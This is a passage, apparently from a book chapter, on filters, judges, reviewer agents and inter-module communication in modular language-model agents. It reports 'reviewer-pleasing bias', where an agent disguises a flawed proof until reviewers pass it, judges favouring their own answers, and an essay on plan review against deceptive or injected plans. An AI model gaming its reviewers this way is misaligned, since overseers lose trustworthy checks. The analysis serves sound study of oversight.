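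A filter can *gate*, passing or rejecting each candidate according to a fixed standard. It can *rank* the candidates and pass only the best. Or it can *criticise*, returning a candidate with a list of faults so that the proposer can try again. On the server, a gate might reject every remedy that touches customer data. If all four remedies do, the gate correctly passes none, whereas a ranking would still pass one of them. Criticism lets the proposer fix a remedy with one fault, such as a plan to move the backups to a disk that is nearly full. The Monitor in the Modular Agentic Planner combined a gate with criticism, and removing it reduced that agent's performance more than any other change.

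### When good ideas are rare

Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, and a filter passes 90 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones. The filter passes 18 of the 20 good ideas and 98 of the 980 bad ones. Only about 16 percent of the ideas that pass are good, even though the filter judges 90 percent of all the ideas correctly.

If a second filter has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors independently, it passes about 16 of the 18 good ideas and 10 of the 98 bad ones, which raises the share of good ideas to about 62 percent. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes all 116 ideas. The errors of two instances of one model usually partly overlap, so the second instance helps, but less than an independent filter would.

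The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that an idea is good start at 1 to 49. Each filter multiplies them by the ratio of its acceptance rates for good and bad ideas, here 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 9 to 49 after one filter and 81 to 49 after two. With a third independent filter, 94 percent of the accepted ideas would be good, but the three filters together would reject about five of the original 20 good ideas.

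The share of good ideas among the survivors also depends on which kind of error a developer reduces. If the single filter rejected no good ideas, that share would rise only from 15.5 to 16.9 percent. If it passed 5 percent of the bad ideas instead of 10, the share would rise to 27 percent. The filter should therefore be strict when good ideas are rare and new ones are easy to generate.

### Why more candidates stop helping

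Since ideas are cheap, a developer might simply draw more of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for what happens. The agent draws N candidates, filters them, and submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If it accepts none, that counts as a failure. Let p be the chance that a candidate is good, τ the chance that the filter accepts a good one, and f the chance that it accepts a bad one. A candidate is then both good and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The agent submits a good candidate with probability

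S(N) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of good candidates among those that pass, and it does not depend on N. With the numbers above, it is 0.018/0.116, the same 15.5 percent as before. The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which grows with N but cannot exceed 1.

| Ideas drawn | At least one is good | Submitted idea is good, one filter | Submitted idea is good, two independent filters |
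|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 14% |
| 50 | 64% | 15.5% | 46% |
| 100 | 87% | 15.5% | 58% |

With one filter, nearly all the benefit comes from the first 20 or 30 ideas. Generating more makes the pool more likely to contain a good idea but doesn't make the agent more likely to submit it.

Real systems show the same gap. In data that Iyengar reanalysed, a small Llama model given many attempts got the right answer at least once on 98 percent of a set of mathematics problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote over its answers stayed near 43 percent. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already reported that accuracy levels off at around 100 samples, both with voting and with selection by a trained scoring model.

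The table also overstates how quickly a good idea turns up, because it assumes every task is equally hard. Llama solved a problem 27 percent of the time on average. If that rate applied to every problem, ten tries would produce a right answer for 96 percent of them. The measured solve rates give only 61 percent, because Llama almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model, Gemma, tended to do poorly on the same ones.

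Answers that pass the filter are less reliable on hard tasks, where fewer candidates are good. If half the candidates are good, 90 percent of those that pass the example filter are good, compared with 16 percent if only one candidate in fifty is. An answer that passes only after a long run of failures has probably come from a hard task, so it deserves less trust than one that passes at once. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-marked mathematics answers that an automatic check had accepted. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. A scaffold could easily report the number of attempts along with the answer.

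Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, also penalized mistakes. They had models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then gave one point if that program was right and deducted up to eight if it was wrong. Even when they ignored the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because further attempts mostly went to hard problems. For a weak model with a large penalty for mistakes, the best number could be zero. In the example with one filter, the odds of 9 to 49 mean that submitting an idea is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad idea is less than about a fifth of the gain from a good one.

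Iyengar shows that as the pool grows, the success rate of an agent that ranks its candidates approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores. This limit can be higher or lower than a gate's. If the judge gives its top scores to elegant wrong answers, a larger pool contains more of them.

### Asking the judge again

Taking a majority vote over several calls to the same judge can make it accept more bad ideas as well as more good ones. Suppose a judge accepts a good idea on 90 percent of calls. It always rejects nine in ten bad ideas, but the rest are deceptive, and it accepts those on 80 percent of calls. With one call per idea, it accepts 90 percent of the good ideas and 8 percent of the bad ones, and a majority vote of three calls raises these rates to 97.2 and about 9 percent.

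Voting raises the acceptance rates of both good and bad ideas, but it raises the rate for bad ideas by a larger factor (1.12, compared with 1.08 for good ones). The share of good ideas among those accepted therefore falls from 18.7 to 18.1 percent, and it would fall toward 16.9 percent as the number of calls grew. This happens because voting strengthens whatever the judge tends to do with each idea, and the judge tends to accept the deceptive ones.

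Iyengar found that real model judges met this condition on the competition problems of MATH-500 but not on the science questions of GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

Iyengar recommends a pilot because the best plan depends on the model, the filter and the task. The developer collects 8 to 64 answers for each task, using tasks with known solutions, records which answers the filter accepts, and fits the formula to the results. The developer then uses the fitted formula to predict whether to spend the next dollar on more candidates, another model or more checking. On seven benchmarks, the resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar compared lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. However, the method needs tasks with known answers, which a developer lacks when the agent is supposed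 to find something new.

Some agents store accepted ideas and build on them. *NOVA* (2026) shows mathematically that a wrong idea in the store can influence later proposals, so that the agent keeps producing the same error and its filter has repeated chances to accept it.

### What the filter checks against

Filters differ most in what they check a candidate against. The most reliable is a *proof checker*, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Stroebl and colleagues assume it never accepts a wrong proof. If it wrongly rejects a proof or runs out of time, the agent can try again. But the checker only establishes that the proof fits the formal statement, which may leave out a condition.

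*Tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, so a program can pass and still be wrong on other inputs. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the usual tests in two programming benchmarks and ran much more thorough tests on them. Programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. This limits how much a weaker model can gain from repeated attempts. If 70 percent of its passing programs are correct, no number of attempts will let it match a stronger model that is correct 75 percent of the time on its first try.

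People wrote the tests in that experiment. If a language model writes both the program and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding of the task into both. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined cases in which the tests rested on a false premise. The experimenters counted how often the selector, given 64 candidate programs, chose a wrong one when a right one was available. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference to this rate on one benchmark and only a small difference on another.

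A *trained judge*, often called a reward model, is a network that has learned from labelled examples to score new ones. Its scores are only as reliable as those labels. Zhang and colleagues trained the Judge in their planning system on excellent labels, because a conventional solver had shown which translations worked. A judge trained on people's ratings learns what raters like, including their preference for confident or long answers.

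A *prompted judge* is an ordinary instance instructed to evaluate something. It needs no labels and can assess anything that fits in its context. It can check a candidate only against its instructions, the text it has been given and what its weights contain, so it is the filter most likely to share the proposer's mistakes.

These filters work well in sequence. The server's scaffold can first reject any command that writes to a protected folder, which takes one line of code. It can then run the remaining commands on a copy of the disk and check that the site still loads. Only commands that pass both checks need a model to judge whether the accounts department would object. This order also saves money, since Iyengar counts a test as free but a call to a judge as costing as much as a new candidate.

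### How far to trust a model as judge

Early tests of model judges, on two collections of chatbot conversations, found high agreement with people's preferences. The judges also tended to favor answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers. But agreeing with people about which chat reply is nicer is much easier than finding the flaw in a proof. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, experts re-marked mathematics answers, and model judges marking the same answers reported fewer false acceptances. A judge may therefore miss individual errors and underestimate how unreliable the whole check is.

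A judge's preference for its own output matters most when one model fills every role. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested for this preference with medical questions. Eight models each answered every question and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked it (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Every judge did this, including the two Qwen models, whose answers the panel ranked last. Neither the order of the answers nor knowledge of which model wrote each one explained the effect.

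Some apparent favoritism is due to a lack of ability. A model that cannot solve a problem will probably write a wrong answer and then, as a judge, miss the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to separate favoritism from lack of ability by using comparison models of similar ability. On MATH-500, this removed nearly all of the measured preference on average. The preference fell from 30.6 percent to slightly below zero for a small Llama model, and from 54.1 to 20.0 percent for the largest Qwen model. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, however, 7 of the 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

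Whether the judge in a modular agent favors its own style or repeats its own mistake, it passes bad candidates that a different judge would have stopped. Switching to another model from the same company may not be enough to fix this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites findings that judges also favor models from their own family and models that merely behave like them.

### Twenty-nine attempts at a puzzle

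A same-model judge can still be useful. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system for ARC-AGI-2, a test made of small colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Land reports in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) that the system scored 72.9 percent on unpublished puzzles, at $38.99 per task. This was the highest verified score when the organisers announced it in February 2026. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 54.2 percent at $15.72 per task.

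The system produces up to 29 candidates per puzzle, 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some instances read the grids as text, some receive them as a slightly distorted picture, and some write a program that performs the transformation. Three more instances of GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each reads the complete reasoning behind every candidate in a single context, usually 30,000 to 80,000 tokens, and picks the two most likely answers, giving two points to the first and one to the second. The system submits the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

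Land had tried simpler judges first. One scored each candidate on whether its reasoning was logical, but a candidate can reason logically to a wrong rule that fits the examples. Another looked for ideas that many candidates shared, so it favored the most common answer even when that answer was wrong. In an informal comparison, a mixed panel of GPT, Gemini and Claude judges did worse than three copies of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's advantage as a judge apparently outweighed any preference it had for its own candidates.

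The published records cover a run on 167 public test grids. At least one candidate was right for 144 of them, and the judges chose a right candidate for 127. They also solved one grid for which every candidate was wrong, by combining parts of several. A majority vote over the same candidates would have solved 120. The judging accounted for 13 percent of the total cost and added seven grids, or about four percentage points, so most of the system's score came from having a large and varied pool of candidates.

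One of the seven shows what a judge can do that a vote cannot. Twelve candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another wrong grid, and only one was right. The judges noticed that nearly all the candidates agreed about the main rule but differed over what happens at the border, which the examples did not settle, so they used the two guesses to cover both possibilities. In another puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downward, and the test grid added walls. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges dismissed as outliers the few that accounted for them.

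Land tuned the system on the same public puzzles and took these figures from a single run after the fact. Repeating the run would have cost about $2,400. Land notes that newer models soon narrowed the system's lead over single models at a fraction of the cost.

### Reviewers that must all approve

Google's AI co-mathematician relies on criticism more than on choosing from a pool of candidates. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator that splits a research question into several lines of work, each of which must end in a written report. Several reviewer agents check the report's logic, citations and code. They keep their context between rounds, and the work counts as complete only when every reviewer approves. If the writing agent cannot satisfy them, it escalates the problem, and the user sees the unfinished report with a warning. This is much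 safer than MAP's rule of using the latest proposal after ten failed checks.

In May 2026 the system correctly answered 23 of 48 problems (48 percent) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. This was a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model on which Google had built the system, scored 19 percent. Epoch AI, which runs the test, entered the problems itself so that the developers never saw them. The comparison does not show how much the reviewers contributed, because the system also searched the literature, pursued several approaches in parallel and had no limit on tokens. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version without reviewers. They do describe a combinatorics problem in another test set where the reviewers found several errors, similar to ones that single models had made, and the agent eventually corrected them.

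They also report two ways the reviewing fails. In the first, which they call reviewer-pleasing bias, an agent cannot repair a flawed argument but keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer see the flaw. People can also find such arguments hard to untangle. Repeated attempts alone make it likely that a flawed report will pass. If it had a 10 percent chance of passing each round, and the rounds were independent, it would have a 65 percent chance of passing within ten rounds. The reviewers' comments could raise that chance further by showing the agent which passages to disguise. Limiting the number of rounds would help, as would a final check by a new instance that has not read the earlier exchange.

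In the second failure, the writer and the reviewers never agree. The report goes back and forth between them, and its reasoning becomes increasingly detached from reality. Early users learned to recognise this state and to trust the results less. A scaffold could also detect it easily by counting rejected drafts.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Unlike Google's benchmark problems, research questions usually have no definite answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with that. The team obtained two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an agent the research question from each. One question concerned the personas of language models, and the other how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with helpers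 and tools, had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. Both were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas much like the original researchers', but dropped the ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests and wrote up the negative results as findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way.

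Both agents had a filter, a separate instance that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form and was told to review like a qualified referee. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' objections, such as the use of hand-picked examples. But it listed serious faults next to trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, when they needed to start again with a better design. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools available to them, which recommended accepting early drafts.

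The reviewer's perfect record does not show that it can tell good papers from bad. Both papers were bad, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. Measuring how often the reviewer rejects good work would require giving it good papers too. The study cannot provide reliable rates, because it covered only two projects and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. It does show that detecting a bad result is different from knowing what to do about it.

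A line of code could have caught one of the failures, because it required no judgement to detect. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS rejects without review any paper longer than nine pages.

### Correct, and worth having

A reviewer can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions without knowing whether the theorem matters. Zheng and colleagues say that automated reviewers are good at catching algebra slips and missing citations, but lack the intuition to judge a paper's depth or significance. Similarly, the experts in the Kirgis study complained mainly that the agents' papers answered small questions nobody had much reason to ask, not that the calculations were wrong.

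A command can check whether moving the backups frees forty gigabytes on the server, but whether old customer photographs are worth the space they take up depends on what the owner wants. Sometimes the owner can write this down ("keep anything a customer uploaded"), which gives the filter a standard to apply. But people often discover what they want only when they see the options. For example, a founder choosing a company name may reject forty before noticing that all the appealing ones are short.

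Judgements of value also lack an answer key. The base-rate calculation needs the shares of good and bad ideas that a filter passes. A developer can measure both for arithmetic, but for research directions somebody first has to decide which ideas were good, and experts may disagree. NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. When experts disagree this much, it is hard for a model judge to agree closely with any one of them, and low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is wrong.

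### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

Most of these filters assess a finished answer. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, an essay Seth Herd wrote when AutoGPT was the best-known language agent, proposes one that assesses plans before the agent acts on them. For each plan, the scaffold starts a new instance that took no part in making it. This instance answers scripted prompts about how the plan could fail to achieve its goals and what its worst side effect might be. Other instances estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and ordinary code averages their estimates. The agent then revises the plan or, if the estimated harm is too severe and too likely, consults a person.

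Herd's main argument for the scheme is that developers will want a reviewer anyway, to catch plans that won't work, and that adding questions about harm takes little extra effort. He also argues that if one instance produced a deliberately harmful plan, perhaps because its context had led it to imitate a malicious character, it would have to deceive a whole set of other instances.

The reviewer is "independent" in the sense that it has not read the discussion that led to the plan. This does not guarantee that its errors are independent, which the filter calculation depends on. Herd acknowledges that models have serious blind spots and that text hidden in the plan's description could mislead the reviewer as well. He also expects developers to weaken a review that uses too many resources or blocks too many plans.

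That last pressure could be strong, because harmful plans are presumably rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and the review flags 90 percent of harmful plans and 10 percent of harmless ones. It would flag about 101 of every 1,000 plans, and about 100 of those would be harmless. A person who had to approve them all would soon stop reading them. For half of the flagged plans to be harmful, the review could flag only about one in 1,100 harmless plans. The scheme therefore needs either a very precise reviewer or a scaffold that sends only irreversible actions to review.

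Herd concludes that internal review is not reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised, and he recommends using it alongside other safeguards, including review by people outside the agent. Even perfect internal review would only hold the agent to its stated goals, which the agent might interpret differently from the person who wrote them.

### Leaving the last choice to a person

Drexler wanted people to make the final choice, and the arithmetic of filters supports this for a reason unrelated to danger. Only 16 percent of the ideas that pass the single filter are good, so an agent that picks one at random will probably pick a bad one. If the agent instead shows a person five of them, the chance that at least one is good is 57 percent, and a person who can recognise a good idea will find it. With two independent filters, the chance is 99 percent. Without any filter, it is less than 10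 percent.

The filter's task is to save the reader time, and it can do that even with a fairly high error rate. To fill a list of five ideas, the agent must generate about 43 with one filter or about 190 with two, but the person reads only five.

Having a person select outputs works for names and remedies, which take seconds to read. It works less well for proofs. Zheng and colleagues note that an AI system can write a twenty-page attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. People also judge inconsistently, as the NeurIPS committees did. So it makes sense to reserve human judgment for choices that depend on what somebody wants or that nobody can undo, and to let code and tests handle the rest.

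People can also find value in what a filter has rejected. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the AI co-mathematician an open problem about finite groups. One line of work produced a proof, but a reviewer agent found a gap, so the system marked the proof as incorrect rather than deleting it, as a strict filter would have. Lackenby read the proof anyway, found the strategy very clever, and realised from the reviewer's criticism that he knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof.

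## Messages and shared memory between modules

Lackenby could repair the rejected proof because the AI co-mathematician had kept both the proof and the reviewer's objection where he could read them. Modules also need a way to read what other modules have found. The simplest way is for one module to send another a direct message. All the modules can also read from and write to a shared store, or the scaffold can maintain a *workspace*, a small area whose contents it selects and broadcasts to every module.

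### Direct messages

A direct message uses little compute, since only the recipient has to process it. But the sender has to predict what the recipient will need, and the recipient can't look up anything the sender left out. If the server's forecaster reports only that deleting the logs would free forty gigabytes, the chooser won't have the information that the accounts department needs the logs.

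*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) measured such omissions with two Qwen models that had to pool their facts in a discussion limited to 64 tokens. On one set of questions, the smaller model made 10 errors and the larger made 7. Each time, a necessary fact was missing from the discussion, and the same model answered correctly when it received all the facts. The rules of the discussion partly caused the omissions. The first speaker's three relevant facts took 19 tokens and would have fit within its 21-token limit, but its instructions allowed at most two facts. When each sender chose its facts independently, with 32 tokens and a limit of four facts, the models answered all 60 questions correctly.

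A sender could avoid omissions by passing on its whole context, but then the recipient has to read all of it. Long contexts also make models less accurate, even when they contain all the relevant information. *Slipstream* (2026) cites measured losses of 13.9 to 85 percent.

### What summaries leave out

The usual compromise is to pass on a summary. Claude Code's helpers return one. Long-running agents also summarise their own history when their context fills up, which developers call *compaction*. This is very similar to summarising for another agent, and the compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) tells the model to write a handoff "for another agent", covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. The new context contains the original task, the summary, and the latest action with its result.

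*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules that agents had to follow during long tasks. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, almost none would have been left after ten, so a rule that survives the first summary seems fairly likely to last. The agents kept their goal and their progress, which they could recover by rereading their files, whereas the rules existed only in the context.

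In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than descriptions of what to build. On the server, compaction would therefore be more likely to drop "do not restart the site during office hours" than "free forty gigabytes". Saving the full history to a file did not consistently improve results, perhaps because an agent that has lost a rule has no reason to look for it. It is safer for the scaffold to copy the rules into every new context, as it can with the user's request.

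A summary can also present a guess as a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The model may make up a plan while writing the summary, and the agent can't later distinguish that plan from something it has observed. Labelling each statement as observed, inferred or planned would help.

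Some models write better summaries than others. *CompactionRL* (2026) kept the acting model fixed, changed the model that wrote the summaries, and found that task success depended on the quality of the summaries. A developer with one strong model available could therefore try using it to write the summaries.

### A shared store

A module can write a finding to a shared store without specifying which other modules will need it. A store also requires fewer connections, since twenty modules would need 380 one-way channels to message each other directly but only 20 connections to the store.

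The difficulty is finding the right entry. Many stores are *vector databases*. A network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The database then returns the entries whose vectors are closest to that of the query. A common measure of closeness between a query q and an entry e is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

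This measure doesn't reflect whether an entry is true or current. The entries "The disk is 96 percent full", written at nine o'clock, and "The disk is 61 percent full", written at ten, have nearly the same vector, so a search may return either. The scaffold can fix this by timestamping each measurement and replacing old ones with new ones.

Contradictions are harder to resolve. If one module writes that nobody needs the logs and another writes that the accounts department needs them, the newer entry isn't necessarily the right one. The store should record who wrote each entry and on what evidence, so that another module can check it.

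An entry can also go out of date after a module reads it but before the module acts on it. Suppose the store lists 50 gigabytes free on a second disk. Two modules read this at the same time, and each starts moving 30 gigabytes there. Database programmers solved this problem with version numbers. A module must first reserve the space by updating the entry, and the update fails if the entry's version number has changed since the module read it. The second module then has to read the entry again, and finds only 20 gigabytes left.

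### The Concurrent Modular Agent

*A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes two robots built around a shared store. Each module is a separate piece of code that runs at its own pace and usually calls a language model. It can interact with the outside world, read and write to the store, or send a text message to another module. Unlike the Modular Agentic Planner, where code determines which module runs next, this design has no central loop to do so, and the agent can therefore watch, plan and speak at the same time.

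The simpler robot, Plantbot, is a living plant on a mobile base. One module describes what the camera sees, and another turns soil readings into sentences such as "The soil is dry". An action module reads the store, decides whether to move and writes instructions for the motors. In an earlier version, a central chat module combined all the reports and drove the robot, but in the new version that module only talks to people.

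The other robot, ALTER3, is a humanoid with about 20 modules. One summarises the ten latest memories, and another picks memories to delete. Three modules called Magi exchange messages with each other, so that the robot does more than react to its surroundings. Others write reports on the whole system, compose an autobiography from the last 20 memories, and rewrite the system prompts of important modules. Several modules switch on or off depending on the reports. A few modules therefore have a lot of influence over the rest, although there is no central loop.

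ALTER3 spent about 14 hours in public at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale, talking with visitors. When nobody was talking to it, it adjusted its prompts and looked at its hands. Maruyama and colleagues recorded when each module produced output and found that modules switched on and off over the day. They report that the robot remained coherent and developed signs of a personality.

The autobiography also shows how material spreads through a shared store. One Magi module had suggested juggling flaming torches to hold the visitors' attention. The autobiography repeated the idea and added a "risk-to-engagement ratio" of 73 percent spectacle to 27 percent chaos. No module in the published design calculates this ratio, so the language model probably invented it. A module reading the same sentence in the server's store could treat the figure as a measurement.

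Maruyama and colleagues claim that the design is robust and can grow almost without limit, but they did not test either claim. They did not compare the robots with a single-instance agent, remove modules to see which ones mattered, deliberately stop a module, or measure coherence. When one module stops, the others keep running, but its last entries stay in the store. If Plantbot's soil module failed just after writing "The soil is dry", the action module could keep responding as if the soil were dry long after someone had watered the plant. A simple test would be to stop each module in turn and count the wrong actions that follow.

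### Global workspace designs

The idea of broadcasting selected information comes from *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain consciousness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the brain as having many specialised processors, such as those for vision or movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. The brain selects one piece of information at a time and broadcasts it to all of them, so that any of them can use it. On this theory, being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace. Space is limited, so contents compete for it. Entry is sudden. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either spreads widely and sustains itself, which the theory calls *ignition*, or dies away.

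*Unified Mind Model* (Hu and Ying, 2025) applies the theory to language-model agents. Hu and Ying wrote the paper in March 2023 and released it two years later. The last column of the table shows their scheme applied to the server.

| Global workspace theory | Unified Mind Model | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised processors | Specialist modules: tools, long-term memory, input and output | Log search, backup tool, record of past repairs |
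| Workspace | Central processing module: gathers information and plans the next step | The text from which the agent chooses a remedy |
| Background context | Driver system: sets goals and monitors progress | "Free some space without taking the site down" |

The central module assembles a "Thought", a structured prompt containing the instructions, recent conversation and actions, observations, relevant memories, profiles of the user and agent, and the date. A language model reads the Thought and writes a decision, which the specialists carry out. Their results go into the next Thought.

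In global workspace theory, every specialist receives the decision. MindOS, the software that Hu and Ying built on their model, instead sends each instruction only to the tools that need it, which they say is much more efficient. This makes MindOS more like a prompted orchestrator than a global workspace.

Broadcasting a 500-token text to 20 modules means they read 10,000 tokens in total every cycle, compared with 1,000 if the text goes only to the two modules that need it. The extra reading is worthwhile when nobody can predict which module has the relevant information. For example, a module that handles tax records might have information that explains why the server's old logs matter.

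A workspace can also fail at the selection step. No module receives information that the scaffold does not select, and if the scaffold selects a mistake, every module works from it. This could make the modules' errors more alike, as debate did in Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams.

### A workspace inside one model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like a global workspace develops within a single language model during training. They looked for patterns of internal activity that a model could readily put into words. Using a thousand prompts, they measured how a small change in one layer affects, on average, which words the model produces at that point or later. This gave them a pattern for each word in the vocabulary. They call the collection of patterns the J-space.

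The model uses the J-space for much more than reporting. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency with Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Different parts of the network were therefore using the same pattern. The J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

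Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the full architecture described by global workspace theory. The model has no clearly separate processors for a workspace to connect, and information passes through its layers in one direction, whereas the brain has loops. Dehaene and Naccache consider the finding a landmark but add that ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated.

The result suggests that flexible reasoning benefits from a common format that many parts can read. It does not show that connecting several instances through a workspace would bring the same benefit. The circuits in one model were trained together to read and write the J-space, whereas the instances in a scaffold usually have had no joint training. A single-instance agent also has this internal workspace, so an external one must add something more to be useful.

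Messages can also omit information that is present in the model's J-space. When the model read fabricated search results, its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "injection", but its written output did not always mention suspicion. If a search module passed on such results without a warning, the chooser would have to detect the problem again from less evidence. Within one instance, later steps can draw on the internal states computed for earlier text, but a separate instance receives only the words. A developer can reduce this loss by instructing each module to report doubts about its sources.

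### Sentences, records and internal states

Messages can be ordinary sentences or records with fixed fields. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a format with fields for the sender, the recipient, the type of message (such as "propose" or "reject"), the content, the message it answers and the time. A scaffold can sort such records or return an incomplete one to its sender without calling a model.

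Strict formats cause trouble for some models. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) had 14 models request tools either in plain language or in a structured format. Plain language used 25.2 percent fewer tokens. Two models scored 39.4 and 33.8 percent with plain language but zero with the structured format, mostly because they could not produce valid records. GPT-5 did about equally well with both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 points better with the structured format. The study tested requests to tools, so it is only indirect evidence about messages between modules.

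Compressing the records carries a similar risk. *Notation Matters* (2026) compared JSON, the usual format for records, with two shorter notations. One of them, TOON, used up to 18 percent fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by about 9 points. The losses grew over several turns, because each misread record led to more reasoning. A sensible compromise is to use fixed fields for what the scaffold needs, such as the sender and the time, and ordinary sentences for everything else.

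Modules can also exchange their internal states without turning them into text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). The internal state that produced it might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, though much of that may be useless to the recipient. Most methods for exchanging internal states pass on the *KV cache*, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines as the keys and values, two sets of numbers that a model computes for each token and reuses as it writes. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the sender's cache to the cache of the recipient's system prompt. The recipient then continues as if it had read the sender's context. Both instances must use the same model, unless a developer trains a converter between two models.

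Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the content of the cache explains the improvements that developers have reported. They gave the recipient either the right cache or one from a different question. In one test, the sender read four invented facts, and the recipient, which had not seen the facts, had to pick the right name from four. Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs with the right cache, but only about 24 percent with a cache of irrelevant facts, roughly what guessing would give. It also answered every question correctly when it read the facts as text, though this was a check rather than a full comparison between caches and text.

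The results were very different on standard tests that the recipient could solve alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 93.68 percent with either the right or the wrong cache. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4. Having a normal cache evidently helped, but its content hardly mattered.

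These results came from LatentMAS, which passes on the full cache. Two other systems did much worse on the invented facts. KVComm, which sends only some of the layers, reached about 32 percent with the right cache and 23 percent with the wrong one. C2C, which converts one model's cache for another model to use, showed no detectable transfer of the facts.

A message format cannot add information that no module has, and even a perfect message may make no difference to a module that can solve the problem alone. A developer should therefore first find out which facts a module lacks. If those facts fit in a few sentences, the developer has little reason to send a cache, which people cannot read, instead of text.

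### Same model, different context handling

How a scaffold handles context can greatly affect results even with only one instance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

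| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra's notes were dense and precise, written in a shorthand it had made up for the games, but they evidently left out much that the preserved reasoning and compacted history retained.

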